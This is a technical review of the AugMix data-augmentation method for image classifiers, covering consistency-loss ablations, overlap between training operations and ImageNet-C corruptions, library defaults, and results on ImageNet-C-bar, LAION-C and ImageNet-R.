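
The individual corruption errors are more informative than the overall average, so this table shows how many points they fall at each step, averaged within each corruption family.

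| Family | Standard to random chains | Random chains to AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 9.3 | 5.0 |
| Blur | 1.8 | 11.8 |
| Weather | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Digital | 4.8 | 8.3 |

Random chains account for most of the error reduction on noise and almost none on blur. Zoom blur error rises by one point with random chains, then falls by 15 points with the full method. Going from random chains to the full method helps contrast most, reducing its error by 17 points. It is hard to see why longer training, which might lower errors generally, would favour blur and contrast so strongly.

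ImageNet-P, a separate test of stability, shows a similar gap. It consists of short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, and the score is how often the network's prediction changes, as a percentage of AlexNet's rate. Standard training scored 57.2, random chains 52.2 and AugMix 37.4, so random chains alone gave only about a quarter of AugMix's improvement.

In that test, Random AutoAugment* scored 42 on sequences that shift the picture, against 43 for standard training and 25 for AugMix. Two of the nine operations shift the image, so Random AutoAugment* trains on many shifted photographs with their labels, but this did very little to steady the network's answers. The consistency loss directly penalises changes in the answer, so it is the likelier source of AugMix's improvement, but this remains a guess without a run that uses blending and no consistency loss.

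### Why blending may help with blur

Averaging copies of a photograph shifted by different amounts spreads each edge over several positions, as blur does. *PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) shows examples in which shifted and sheared copies mixed with the original resemble defocus blur and motion blur. On CIFAR-10, mixing a solarized copy with the original gives speckles similar to impulse noise. Averaging misaligned copies also tends to reduce contrast, because bright parts of one copy fall on dark parts of another. This would fit the large gain on the contrast corruption.

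They tested the idea by measuring visual similarity. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they made the 75 corrupted versions used in the benchmark and 100 augmented versions, then found the augmented version closest to each corrupted one. They measured the cosine distance between SimCLRv2's internal representations of the two images. SimCLRv2 is a network trained on unlabeled images.

| Images compared with the corruptions | Average smallest distance (thousandths) |
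|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 25.4 |
| AugMix's chains, without blending | 20.6 |
| AugMix's blended images | 17.5 |
| PRIME's chains, without blending | 10.6 |
| PRIME's blended images | 7.7 |

The augmentation method PRIME replaces AugMix's nine operations with random filters, smooth random warps and random changes to the colour curves. It blends images much as AugMix does, but gives the original image a quarter of the weight on average instead of half.

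Blending brought the closest images 15% nearer to the corruptions for AugMix and 27% nearer for PRIME. This suggests that blending helps partly by imitating some of the test corruptions, and not only by keeping training images realistic. The comparison measured images, not trained networks, so it can't show how much the resemblance improves accuracy.

In the doctoral thesis *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, Modas (2022) reports results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with AugMix's blended images but without the Jensen-Shannon loss. It classified 82.8% of corrupted images correctly, against 72.5% with standard training. Accuracy rose by 22 points on the noises and 13 on the blurs, but by only 3 or 4 on the weather corruptions. Training used both random operations and blending, so the result doesn't separate their effects, but it does show that large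 gains on blur don't require the loss.

### The loss on ImageNet-100

The most useful independent test of the loss also comes from Modas's thesis. It uses a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. The table gives accuracy, so higher is better.

| Training | All corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
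| Standard | 49.7% | 27.3% | 48.6% | 54.8% | 62.6% | 88.0% |
| AugMix without the loss | 55.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 57.0% | 64.2% | 88.0% |
| AugMix with the loss | 60.7% | 44.8% | 63.1% | 60.7% | 70.3% | 88.7% |
| PRIME without the loss | 68.8% | 78.8% | 58.3% | 66.0% | 74.8% | 87.1% |
| PRIME with the loss | 71.6% | 80.2% | 64.5% | 67.0% | 76.7% | 85.9% |

In AugMix, the operations and blending together add 5.5 points, and the loss adds another 5.5. The loss accounts for half of the gain, compared with at most about a fifth on CIFAR. It helps with every family of corruptions and accounts for nearly four fifths of the improvement on digital ones.

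Two less direct results support the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues almost certainly used blending alone, without the loss, and their mCE of 72.8 on full ImageNet was only 3.9 points better than standard training. MosaicML also left out the loss, and its gain in clean ImageNet accuracy was only a third of what Hendrycks and colleagues report for the full method. MosaicML's operations included contrast and brightness, which overlap with the test corruptions, so its model could not have given a fair ImageNet-C score.

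With PRIME, the loss adds 2.8 points, about an eighth of the total gain, mostly on blur corruptions. It also lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points, whereas with AugMix it raises clean accuracy slightly. The loss seems to add less when the operations already cover more of the test corruptions.

The choice of operations can matter more than the loss. Modas and colleagues trained networks with each of PRIME's three kinds of operation separately, again without the loss. Random filters alone reached 64.1% accuracy on the corrupted images, better than the full AugMix method, while colour changes reached 59.9% and warps 53.8%. On full ImageNet, PRIME without the loss had an mCE of 57.5, compared with 65.3 for the released AugMix model. The two models had different training histories, because PRIME started from a network already trained on ImageNet, but the gap of nearly eight points shows that good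 scores on ImageNet-C do not depend on the loss. These results do not settle whether PRIME's operations are too similar to the test corruptions.

### Other measurements of the loss on CIFAR

Erichson and colleagues ran an ablation study of NoisyMix on CIFAR-100-C with a 28-layer Wide ResNet. NoisyMix combines AugMix's images and loss with noise and feature mixing, its form of Mixup.

| Parts used | Accuracy without the loss | Accuracy with the loss |
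|---|---|---|
| AugMix's blended images | 64.0% | 66.9% |
| Blended images, feature mixing and noise | 68.6% | 71.9% |

Standard training reached 47.4%. Without feature mixing or noise, the gain was 19.5 points, of which blended images alone supplied 16.6 and the loss added 2.9. With feature mixing and noise, the loss added 3.3 points. Both figures for the loss are in line with the 3.9 points that Hendrycks and colleagues found. In this experiment too, the images mattered much more than the loss on CIFAR.

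The gain from the loss shrinks when another method already makes the network less sensitive to small changes. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, combined AugMix with three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Adding the loss raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 87.8% to 89.0%, from 88.3% to 89.0%, and from 88.5% to 89.6%. These gains of about one point are no larger than the spread between Erichson and colleagues' AugMix runs, although the improvement in all three cases is some evidence of a real effect.

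*Puzzle Mix* (Kim, Choo and Song, 2020) combines the most informative regions of two photographs and mixes their labels to match. Using this method on two AugMix images in place of the consistency loss lowered CIFAR-100-C error from 32.2% to 29.9% and clean error from 20.5% to 16.5%. It needs one extra network evaluation per batch, while the loss needs two. Puzzle Mix may have worked with AugMix where ordinary Mixup failed because it is designed to keep the important parts of both objects visible. The published comparison shows that a method needing less computation can do better than the loss, but it has no run with AugMix images alone, so it doesn't show how much the loss was contributing.

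### What else changes when the loss is on

These experiments compare training with and without the Jensen-Shannon loss, but turning the loss on also triples the number of images per photograph and applies the label to the original instead of an altered image. A gain could therefore come from the extra images, from training on the clean original, or from the consistency penalty.

A control would train on the same three images with ordinary cross-entropy on each and no JSD. It would use the same number of network inputs, so any remaining advantage of AugMix would have to come from how the loss uses them. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report this control. Until someone runs it, the gain of two to four points on CIFAR is best attributed to the whole procedure rather than to the loss alone.

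When Modas and colleagues trained PRIME with the loss for 50% more epochs, accuracy on corrupted ImageNet-100 images rose from 71.6% to 72.5%. That 0.9-point gain is smaller than the 2.8 points the loss added to PRIME, and much smaller than the 5.5 it added to AugMix. But the loss triples the images in each step, which adds more computation than 50% more epochs does, so this result is only weak evidence of how much of the loss's gain comes from extra computation.

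### How many images the loss should compare

Hendrycks and colleagues preferred two blended images to one or three, but they give no figures for the alternatives. The independent GitHub reimplementation gives figures for these on CIFAR-100-C, apparently from one run per setting.

| Training | Error | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Blended images with labels, no loss | 39.7% | 50 minutes |
| Loss with one blended image | 39.5% | 50 minutes |
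| Loss with two blended images | 36.0% | 100 minutes |
| Loss with three blended images | 36.0% | 143 minutes |

The figures fit what Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and the 39.7% without the loss is very close to their 39.8%. A further result is that, with one blended image, the loss brought almost no benefit over training on labelled blends. If repeated runs confirmed this, it would mean that the network gains mainly from comparing two different distortions of the same photograph. The project is unreviewed and its results come from single runs, so they can only suggest this.

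Training time rises by nearly 50 minutes for each blended image, which suggests that preparing the images, rather than running the network, limited the speed. The increase could be much smaller on a machine with faster image processing.

There is also a hidden difference in the strength of the penalty. Suppose the predictions on the blended images scatter independently, and by small amounts, around the prediction on the original. The average JSD of $n$ predictions is then proportional to

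$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^2$$

With the same $\lambda$, the relative strength of the Jensen-Shannon penalty is 0.25 for two predictions (the clean image and one blended image), 0.44 for three and 0.56 for four. The penalty with one blended image is therefore a little over half as strong as with two. A larger $\lambda$ might remove part of this disadvantage, so it is worth retuning $\lambda$ before ruling out a single blended image, which saves a forward pass.

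### Vision transformers

The usefulness of the loss also depends on the kind of network. Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues (2021), in *How to augment your ViTs?*, trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer of similar size on ImageNet for 100 epochs, with several kinds of augmentation, each with and without the loss. They set $\lambda$ to 12 and removed the operations that overlap with ImageNet-C.

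For the transformer, the loss raised clean accuracy with every augmentation tested, and often raised accuracy on corrupted images by nearly five points. Even random cropping worked better with the loss. For ResNet-50, the loss helped with some augmentations and hurt with others. The most accurate ResNet-50 models on corrupted images still used the loss, with either AugMix or RandAugment, so the mixed results are not a reason to leave the loss out of AugMix.

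They suggest that transformers need more help from augmentation because they build in fewer assumptions about images. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so it treats an object similarly wherever it appears, even before training. A transformer has to learn more of this from the data, and a penalty for changing its answer when an image is augmented may teach it faster than labels alone.

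However, memory limits also forced the runs with the loss to use smaller batches. The transformer trained on batches of 150 photographs with the loss and 400 without it, and the ResNet-50 on batches of 200 and 512. Over the same 100 epochs, the runs with the loss therefore made more than two and a half times as many parameter updates, at the same peak learning rate. The extra updates could have helped the transformer more than the ResNet, because it is harder to train. Training the transformer without the loss at a batch size of 150 would show how much of the five points comes from these updates.

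## Keeping the test corruptions out of training, and checking whether that is enough

Hendrycks and colleagues left five of AutoAugment's operations out of AugMix to avoid overlap with ImageNet-C, and they added no operations that blur images or add noise. A network's ImageNet-C score should then measure its robustness to corruptions that were absent from training. This prevents exact matches, but some of the nine remaining operations produce images that look like the test corruptions. On a second test, built from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, AugMix's gain is about 60% as large.

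### The exclusion rule

The five operations are contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout. Contrast and brightness are also test corruptions, and the sharpness operation can soften an image, which is close to blurring it. The case for excluding colour and Cutout is weaker. Colour changes saturation, which is one of the four extra corruptions for tuning but not one of the 15 test corruptions, and none of the 15 blanks out a square as Cutout does. Hendrycks and colleagues say in their main text that all five operations overlap with the test corruptions, but in an appendix they say only that the operations "may overlap" with them.

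The rule is lenient about autocontrast and equalize, which stay in the list although both change an image's contrast. They usually raise it, while the test corruption lowers it.

Hendrycks and colleagues applied the rule to the competing methods too. They removed the same operations from AutoAugment* and replaced Patch Gaussian with Patch Uniform. Patch Uniform meets the rule, but it still lowered the corruption error by 12 points on each of the three noises, compared with an average of about 5 points on the other 12 corruptions. This is perceptual overlap, in which the training noise and the test noise differ in name and code but look similar.

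### Libraries that put the operations back

Three widely used versions of AugMix break the rule by default. Each adds contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness to the nine operations, for a total of 13.

| Library | Default | How to get the nine operations |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | `all_ops=True`, 13 operations | Set `all_ops=False` |
| MosaicML's Composer | `augmentation_set="all"`, 13 operations | Set `augmentation_set="safe"` |
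| timm, 2020 file | 13 operations | Edit the list in the code |

PyTorch's description of the setting lists the four extra operations but doesn't warn about ImageNet-C. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.algorithms.augmix.augmix* (2022) explains that "safe" leaves out operations found in the ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C tests, but it wrongly describes "all" as the paper's set of augmentations. The paper's set is "safe". MosaicML's documentation warns that "all" is incompatible with testing on ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C. A third option, "original", also contains the four operations and differs from "all" only in how it sets their strength.

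Comments in timm's code mark the four operations as "not in paper". *AutoAugment, RandAugment, and AugMix for PyTorch* (Wightman, 2020) lets users set the severity, number of chains and chain length through a short configuration string, but not drop operations. To drop them, a user has to edit the list itself or pass a different one to the function that builds the operations.

With 13 equally likely operations and chains of one to three operations, about half of all chains and 87% of blended images contain at least one of the four extra operations. PyTorch draws a strength of zero a third of the time, so these operations actually change about 73% of its blended images. At severity 3 the changes are mild, at most 20% in brightness or contrast, so the default may not inflate an ImageNet-C score by much, but with it the score no longer measures performance on unseen corruptions.

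Yang and colleagues' 2026 comparison probably used the PyTorch default, with all 13 operations on, because they list no AugMix setting except severity. PyTorch's TrivialAugment includes the same four operations at much greater strengths, so overlap with the test corruptions may also explain part of its lead over AugMix in that comparison.

### Checks before testing on ImageNet-C

A few minutes of checking can save a training run:

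1. Print the list of operations from the running program, and confirm that it contains only autocontrast, equalize, posterize, solarize, rotate, two shears and two translations.
2. Search the rest of the image pipeline. Many ImageNet recipes include colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness and contrast, and it breaks the rule even if AugMix's own list is correct.
3. Apply the same exclusions to every baseline.
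4. If training starts from an existing network, find out what images and augmentations produced it.
5. Choose settings without looking at scores on the 15 corruptions.
6. Report the 15 corruption errors separately. An unusually large gain on contrast and brightness is a sign of a leak.

If the overlap is discovered only after training, leaving contrast and brightness out of the average corrects only part of the problem, because training with the sharpness operation may also have improved the results on blur. Only retraining with the nine operations fully corrects it.

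### ImageNet-P, which the rule does not cover

Hendrycks and colleagues also report a large gain on ImageNet-P, which measures how often a network's prediction flips between neighbouring frames. Two of its ten kinds of change, translation and rotation, are also AugMix operations, so the score does not measure stability only under unfamiliar changes.

Averaged over all ten, AugMix lowered the flip rate from 57.2% to 37.4% of AlexNet's. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an improvement of approximately 20%, meaning 20 percentage points, which is a relative drop of about a third.

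| Change between frames | Standard | Random chains | AugMix | Drop with AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 57 | 53 | 46 | 11 |
| Shot noise | 55 | 46 | 41 | 14 |
| Motion blur | 62 | 53 | 30 | 32 |
| Zoom blur | 65 | 63 | 47 | 18 |
| Snow | 66 | 59 | 38 | 28 |
| Brightness | 65 | 57 | 46 | 19 |
| Translation | 43 | 42 | 25 | 18 |
| Rotation | 53 | 48 | 32 | 21 |
| Tilt | 57 | 54 | 35 | 22 |
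| Scale | 49 | 47 | 33 | 16 |

The overlap explains little of this gain. Translation and rotation improved by an average of 19.5 points and the other eight by 20.0, so excluding those two would hardly change the result. Random chains, which contain the same translations and rotations, improved the four geometric sequences by less than three points on average and the other six by 6.5.

A more serious concern is that the consistency loss trains a network for almost the same thing that ImageNet-P measures. A network that gave the same answer for every image would have a flip rate of zero, so a low flip rate is good only if the network is also accurate. AugMix meets this condition, with lower clean error than standard training.

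CIFAR-10-P, the smaller version of the test, shows the same thing for adversarial training. Averaged over four networks, predictions changed between neighbouring frames 4.3% of the time with standard training, 2.2% with adversarial training and 1.6% with AugMix. Adversarial training improved stability, but its clean error was more than three times AugMix's.

### Operations that resemble test corruptions

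The exclusion rule assumes that an operation and a corruption are different if their code is different. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tested that assumption in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, beginning with an experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained several networks, each with random versions of a single operation overlaid on one another as in AugMix. They then tested the networks, none of which had trained on blur, on motion blur. Networks trained with geometric operations did much better than the baseline, while those trained with colour operations did no better.

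The likely reason is that overlaid shifted copies resemble motion blur, as the PRIME team's comparison of images also suggested. Mintun and colleagues then asked whether such resemblance predicts how well a trained network performs.

They needed a measure of distance between two ways of altering an image, and the classifier's own internal signals supplied one. The last hidden layer of a network turns each image into a list of numbers, $\hat f(x)$. Mintun and colleagues took a Wide ResNet trained with ordinary crops and flips, applied an alteration $t$ to 100 images, and averaged the lists:

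$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))\big]$$

Two alterations are close if their averages are close. An augmentation method, however, produces many different alterations, and the comparison has to deal with all of them. Mintun and colleagues use the minimal sample distance (MSD), which is the distance from the corruption's average to the nearest of a large sample of alterations:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

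Here $p_a$ is the augmentation method, $\mathbb{A}$ is a sample of 100,000 alterations drawn from it, and $p_c$ is a corruption at one severity.

Using the minimum instead of the average can greatly change the measured distance. Suppose, in one dimension, that a corruption sits at 10, and that 99 of 100 sampled alterations sit at 0 and one at 9. The average alteration is 9.91 away from the corruption, but the MSD is 1. Mintun and colleagues justify the minimum by training networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur. Error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it, so a network can learn from a close match it rarely sees. The distance between averages did not predict this error, because it grew steadily as the share of impulse noise fell.

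### Distance and error across 512 sets of operations

AugMix's nine operations have $2^9 = 512$ subsets, counting the empty one. Mintun and colleagues treated each subset as a separate augmentation method, blended its images as AugMix does, and trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with it. They compared each method's distance from a corruption with its network's error on that corruption. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the methods rank the same by distance as by error, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

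| Family | Rank correlation between distance and error |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 0.76, shot 0.83, impulse 0.90 |
| Blur | defocus 0.83, glass 0.69, motion 0.86, zoom 0.77 |
| Weather | snow 0.65, frost 0.66, fog 0.68, brightness 0.27 |
| Digital | contrast 0.66, elastic 0.77, pixelate 0.35, JPEG 0.33 |

The correlation exceeds 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Computing the distances with VGG, an older design, instead of the Wide ResNet gave a similar pattern. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the correlation is weakest for brightness because brightness is a single simple property that already varies a lot between photographs. The correlation is almost as weak for pixelation and JPEG compression, so something other than this distance determines how much an augmentation helps with these three corruptions.

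The effect can be specific to one type of corruption. Solarize, like impulse noise, leaves bright, wrongly coloured pixels in a picture. Subsets that included solarize were much closer to impulse noise, and networks trained with them made fewer errors on it, but solarize hardly changed the distance to motion blur. Horizontal translation brought subsets much closer to motion blur but hardly changed their distance to impulse noise.

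The overall correlations could partly reflect the number of operations in each subset. A subset with more operations produces more varied alterations, so it tends to have a smaller minimum distance to every corruption. It may also train a better network for reasons unrelated to resemblance. The specificity matters because having more operations wouldn't explain why solarize brings a method closer to impulse noise but not to motion blur.

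In a second experiment, Mintun and colleagues controlled for breadth more directly. They sampled 100,000 of AugMix's alterations, sorted them by distance to the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, and trained networks on fixed subsets, without the consistency loss.

- About 1,000 alterations chosen at random did as well as ordinary AugMix blending, which produces around 5 million different ones in the same training run.
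- About 100 of the alterations closest to the test corruptions did better than ordinary blending, by up to one point.
- Training on the most distant alterations raised error by about five points.

All the alterations came from the same nine operations, and none was an excluded corruption, yet the choice of alterations changed the error by several points. This is the best evidence that resemblance to the test corruptions helps cause the gain, although the experiment did not hold strength fixed, so the distant alterations may also have differed in strength. Random operations need to be varied, but variety beyond a thousand or so combinations added nothing on CIFAR-10-C.

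Using only the closest alterations brings little benefit, which is encouraging. It means a method loses little when most of its training images resemble no particular corruption, so it can cover many kinds of damage at once.

Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale internal signals using averages collected during training. Mintun and colleagues took a network trained on clean images and replaced those averages with ones computed from augmented images, without changing the trained weights. Error on the corruptions still followed the distance between the augmentations and the corruptions, though less closely than after full training. Some of the benefit of augmentation may therefore come from bringing these averages closer to their values on corrupted images.

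### ImageNet-C-bar, a test with less similar corruptions

If much of the gain comes from resemblance to ImageNet-C, the gain should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar and CIFAR-10-C-bar to test this.

They started with 30 new corruptions, adapted from image filters and noise patterns available online, and kept every severity mild enough for a person to recognise the picture. From these they assembled 100,000 candidate tests of ten corruptions each. On every candidate, the error of a network with standard training had to be within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C. Without that condition, a search for corruptions far from ImageNet-C would probably have picked the most destructive ones. The final test contains the ten corruptions that contributed most to a candidate's distance from ImageNet-C. The procedure used only standard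 augmentation, and they fixed it before looking at any method's results, so they did not select corruptions to make AugMix look bad.

The table gives plain error rates for ResNet-50 and each method's gain over standard training on the same test. ANT trains on noise that an adversarial procedure has learned to make harmful.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on C | Gain on C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
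| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method loses part of its gain, and the losses differ enough to change the ranking. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are level on ImageNet-C, but on the new test AugMix is more than four points better. Patch Gaussian trains on one of the 15 corruptions and keeps an eighth of its gain, while AugMix keeps 60%. The last three rows come from single models released by other teams and trained with different settings, so small differences involving them mean little. The other rows are averages over five runs.

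On CIFAR-10, AugMix's gain, averaged over ten runs, shrinks from 15.9 points on CIFAR-10-C to 11.1 on CIFAR-10-C-bar. Its error is 11.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 16.0% on CIFAR-10-C-bar, a difference of 4.9 points. The main table in Mintun, Kirillov and Xie's paper mistakenly lists this difference as +5.9, but their *Supplemental Material* has the correct +4.9.

Mintun and colleagues do not state whether the AugMix networks in these comparisons used the consistency loss, but they appear to have. Their 11.1% error on CIFAR-10-C is close to the 11.2% that Hendrycks and colleagues report for the same Wide ResNet with the loss, and well below the 13.1% without it. The 8.9-point gain on ImageNet is also consistent with using the loss. The full method's 11.4-point gain in mCE in the ImageNet-R paper converts to about 9 points of plain error, whereas the gain that Yang and colleagues measured, almost certainly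 without the loss, converts to about 3.

The distance experiments, with the 512 subsets and the fixed subsets, therefore tested blended images alone, while the shrinkage from 8.9 to 5.3 in the new test was measured with the full method. No run shows how much of the consistency loss's contribution carries over to the new corruptions.

### Where the remaining gain comes from

The average of 5.3 points on ImageNet-C-bar hides very uneven results.

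| Corruption in ImageNet-C-bar | Standard | AugMix | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sample noise | 68.6% | 43.2% | 25.4 |
| Single frequency | 79.0% | 67.4% | 11.6 |
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7% | 76.3% | 8.4 |
| Caustic refraction | 42.8% | 39.2% | 3.6 |
| Checkerboard | 49.4% | 46.1% | 3.3 |
| Perlin noise | 34.3% | 32.4% | 1.9 |
| Sparkles and inverse sparkles, averaged | 54.6% | 54.4% | 0.2 |
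| Plasma noise | 71.7% | 72.2% | −0.5 |
| Brown noise | 37.5% | 38.8% | −1.3 |

Almost half of the total gain comes from blue sample noise, whose place in the test is doubtful. Mintun and colleagues admit that it is conceptually similar to impulse noise, and that their distance measure may have separated the two only because one adds very dark pixels and the other very bright ones. AugMix's average gain on the other nine corruptions is 3.0 points, about a third of its gain on ImageNet-C.

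The single-frequency and sine-wave corruptions account for most of what is left. Both lay a regular wave pattern over the picture, and neither looks much like any of the nine operations. Hendrycks and colleagues added wave patterns of every frequency, one at a time, to the CIFAR-10 test images. A standard network was robust to broad waves but misclassified more than 80% of the images with fine ones, and AugMix made the network far more robust to medium and fine waves. AugMix seems to help with these corruptions by teaching the network to rely less on fine detail, which would help against many others too, whether or not they resemble the training images.

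On the remaining seven corruptions, AugMix gains only about one point on average. These results give no reason to expect it to help with smooth, cloudy interference, like plasma or brown noise.

AugMix does better on CIFAR-10-C-bar, where it lowers error on nine of the ten corruptions. The average gain is still 8.7 points with blue sample noise excluded. Error falls from 21.6% to 12.1% on ripples, from 26.2% to 18.0% on overlaid lines, and from 42.9% to 19.2% on chromatic aberration, which misaligns the colours. Brown noise is again the exception, with error rising slightly from 27.2% to 27.8%.

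AugMix's gains on CIFAR-10-C-bar may still depend on resemblance between the new corruptions and its training augmentations. Mintun and colleagues chose corruptions that were far from those in CIFAR-10-C, but not necessarily far from AugMix's operations. A corruption that looks nothing like motion blur can still resemble a sheared photograph. When they repeated the 512-subset analysis on CIFAR-10-C-bar, the distance between augmentations and corruptions still predicted error well for many of the new corruptions. The test therefore shows that AugMix helps with corruptions beyond the original 15, but it can't show that AugMix helps with corruptions unlike anything in training.

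### Two readings of the shrinking gain

AugMix keeps 60% of its gain on ImageNet-C-bar and 70% on the CIFAR version, and Mintun and colleagues call the remaining improvement significant. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) summarize Mintun and colleagues as having found that augmentations "only work well because they are similar" to ImageNet-C's corruptions. This comes close to calling AugMix's success on ImageNet-C an accident of the benchmark, and the measurements don't support the word "only".

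Excluding the test corruptions by name does not make ImageNet-C a fair test of unknown corruptions either. When the corruptions change, AugMix loses roughly a third of its gain on CIFAR and two fifths on ImageNet, or two thirds on ImageNet if blue sample noise is set aside. These results suggest that AugMix gives real but uneven protection, and that its ImageNet-C score overstates how well it protects against unfamiliar corruptions.

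AugMix probably does better than Patch Gaussian because its operations are more varied. A method that covers many visible effects is more likely to include one that happens to resemble a new corruption. If so, this resemblance is part of how AugMix works, and it is a problem only when the test favours the same effects as the training.

Mintun and colleagues recommend using one set of corruptions to develop a method and a dissimilar set for the final test. The four extra corruptions that come with ImageNet-C aren't dissimilar enough, because two of them, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, closely resemble corruptions in the main set. ImageNet-C-bar can serve as the final test, and Mintun and colleagues have published the code to generate it. A fair comparison between results on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar uses gains over the same baseline, because the two tests are about equally hard for a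 standard network but not for an augmented one.

Geirhos and colleagues' experiments with two similar-looking noises showed that people can't simply judge resemblance by eye. The distance used by Mintun and colleagues also fails in some cases, such as blue sample noise, so a second test is more reliable than inspecting the operations list.

### When the training images come from the web

The test corruptions can be kept out of training only if someone controls the training images. This is roughly the case for a network trained from scratch on ImageNet, although ImageNet's photographs are JPEG files and some are blurred. Nobody has that control when a network is trained on hundreds of millions of images collected from the web with little filtering.

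Li and colleagues looked for ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION-400M, a collection of web images. They easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and pixelated pictures by searching for the names of the corruptions and related terms. Training on such a collection probably exposes a network to every realistic corruption, and setting `all_ops=False` while fine-tuning it with AugMix can't undo that exposure.

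As an alternative they built LAION-C, with six distortions too artificial to be common online:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each a different photograph of a similar colour.
- Glitched shifts horizontal strips of the picture and its colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars.
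- Stickers pastes patches of other images over it.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each distortion has five intensities, and the task is to sort the images into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair.

The evidence suggests but does not establish that LAION-C is less familiar to models than ImageNet-C. Models do worse on LAION-C, and its images lie further from LAION's in the features of a network trained on web images. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images, is about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. But LAION-C is much more destructive, and Li and colleagues set its top intensity so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess. Strong damage would lower accuracy and increase the distance even if the type of damage were familiar. Mintun and colleagues avoided this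 problem by matching the difficulty of their new test to that of the old one.

One of the LAION-C experiments shows how much training on the test distortions can raise accuracy. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the six distortions applied. Its average accuracy on the distorted test images rose from about 57% to 88%, and on the sticker images from 24.6% to 67.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. They did this to show that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify, and they ask others not to train on LAION-C for any other purpose. The average gain of about 30 points is larger than any augmentation method's gain on ImageNet-C in the comparison by Mintun and colleagues.

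When a network has been pretrained on web images, its ImageNet-C score after fine-tuning with AugMix is little evidence of how it handles unseen corruptions. The useful figure is the difference between that score and the score of the same network fine-tuned for the same time without AugMix, measured on both ImageNet-C and a more artificial test. The difference may well be small, because the pretrained network has less left to learn about noise and blur.

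Exposure to the test corruptions doesn't fully explain how well these large models perform. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers on most of LAION-C's six distortions, which were probably absent from their training data, although people did better on the strongest vertical lines. Training on a very broad range of images seems to give some protection against new kinds of damage, as AugMix's range of operations does on a much smaller scale.

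## Results on ImageNet-R and other natural changes

AugMix helps with some natural changes in images but not with others. It makes a network better at recognising paintings, toys and blurry photographs. On shopfronts in another country, or clothes in unfamiliar poses, the network gains little beyond what it gains on ordinary pictures.

### Paintings, toys and other renditions

Hendrycks and colleagues tested each network on ImageNet-R and on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. The gap in the last column is the difference between the two error rates. The network is ResNet-50 unless the row lists another.

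| Training | Photographs | ImageNet-R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 54.0 |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 51.8 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 8.9% | 58.5% | 49.6 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |
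| ResNet-101, standard | 7.1% | 60.7% | 53.6 |
| ResNet-152, standard | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |

The gap between the two errors matters because a network can improve on renditions just by becoming better at recognising objects in general. AugMix lowered the error on photographs by 0.8 points and the error on renditions by 5.0, so the gap shrank by 4.2 points. The errors themselves matter too. Adversarial training has the smallest gap in the table only because it made the network much worse on photographs, and it also raised the error on renditions.

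Even 4.2 points is too high an estimate of AugMix's specific benefit, because larger standard networks also narrow the gap as they improve. ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, has the same 7.1% error on photographs as the AugMix network, and AugMix beats it on renditions by only 1.8 points. AugMix has a larger lead over a network of its own size, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million labelled images. Pretraining lowered that network's error on photographs to 7.0%, but its error on renditions was still 3.9 points above AugMix's. Depending on the comparison, two to four points of AugMix's five-point improvement on renditions go beyond its general gain in accuracy.

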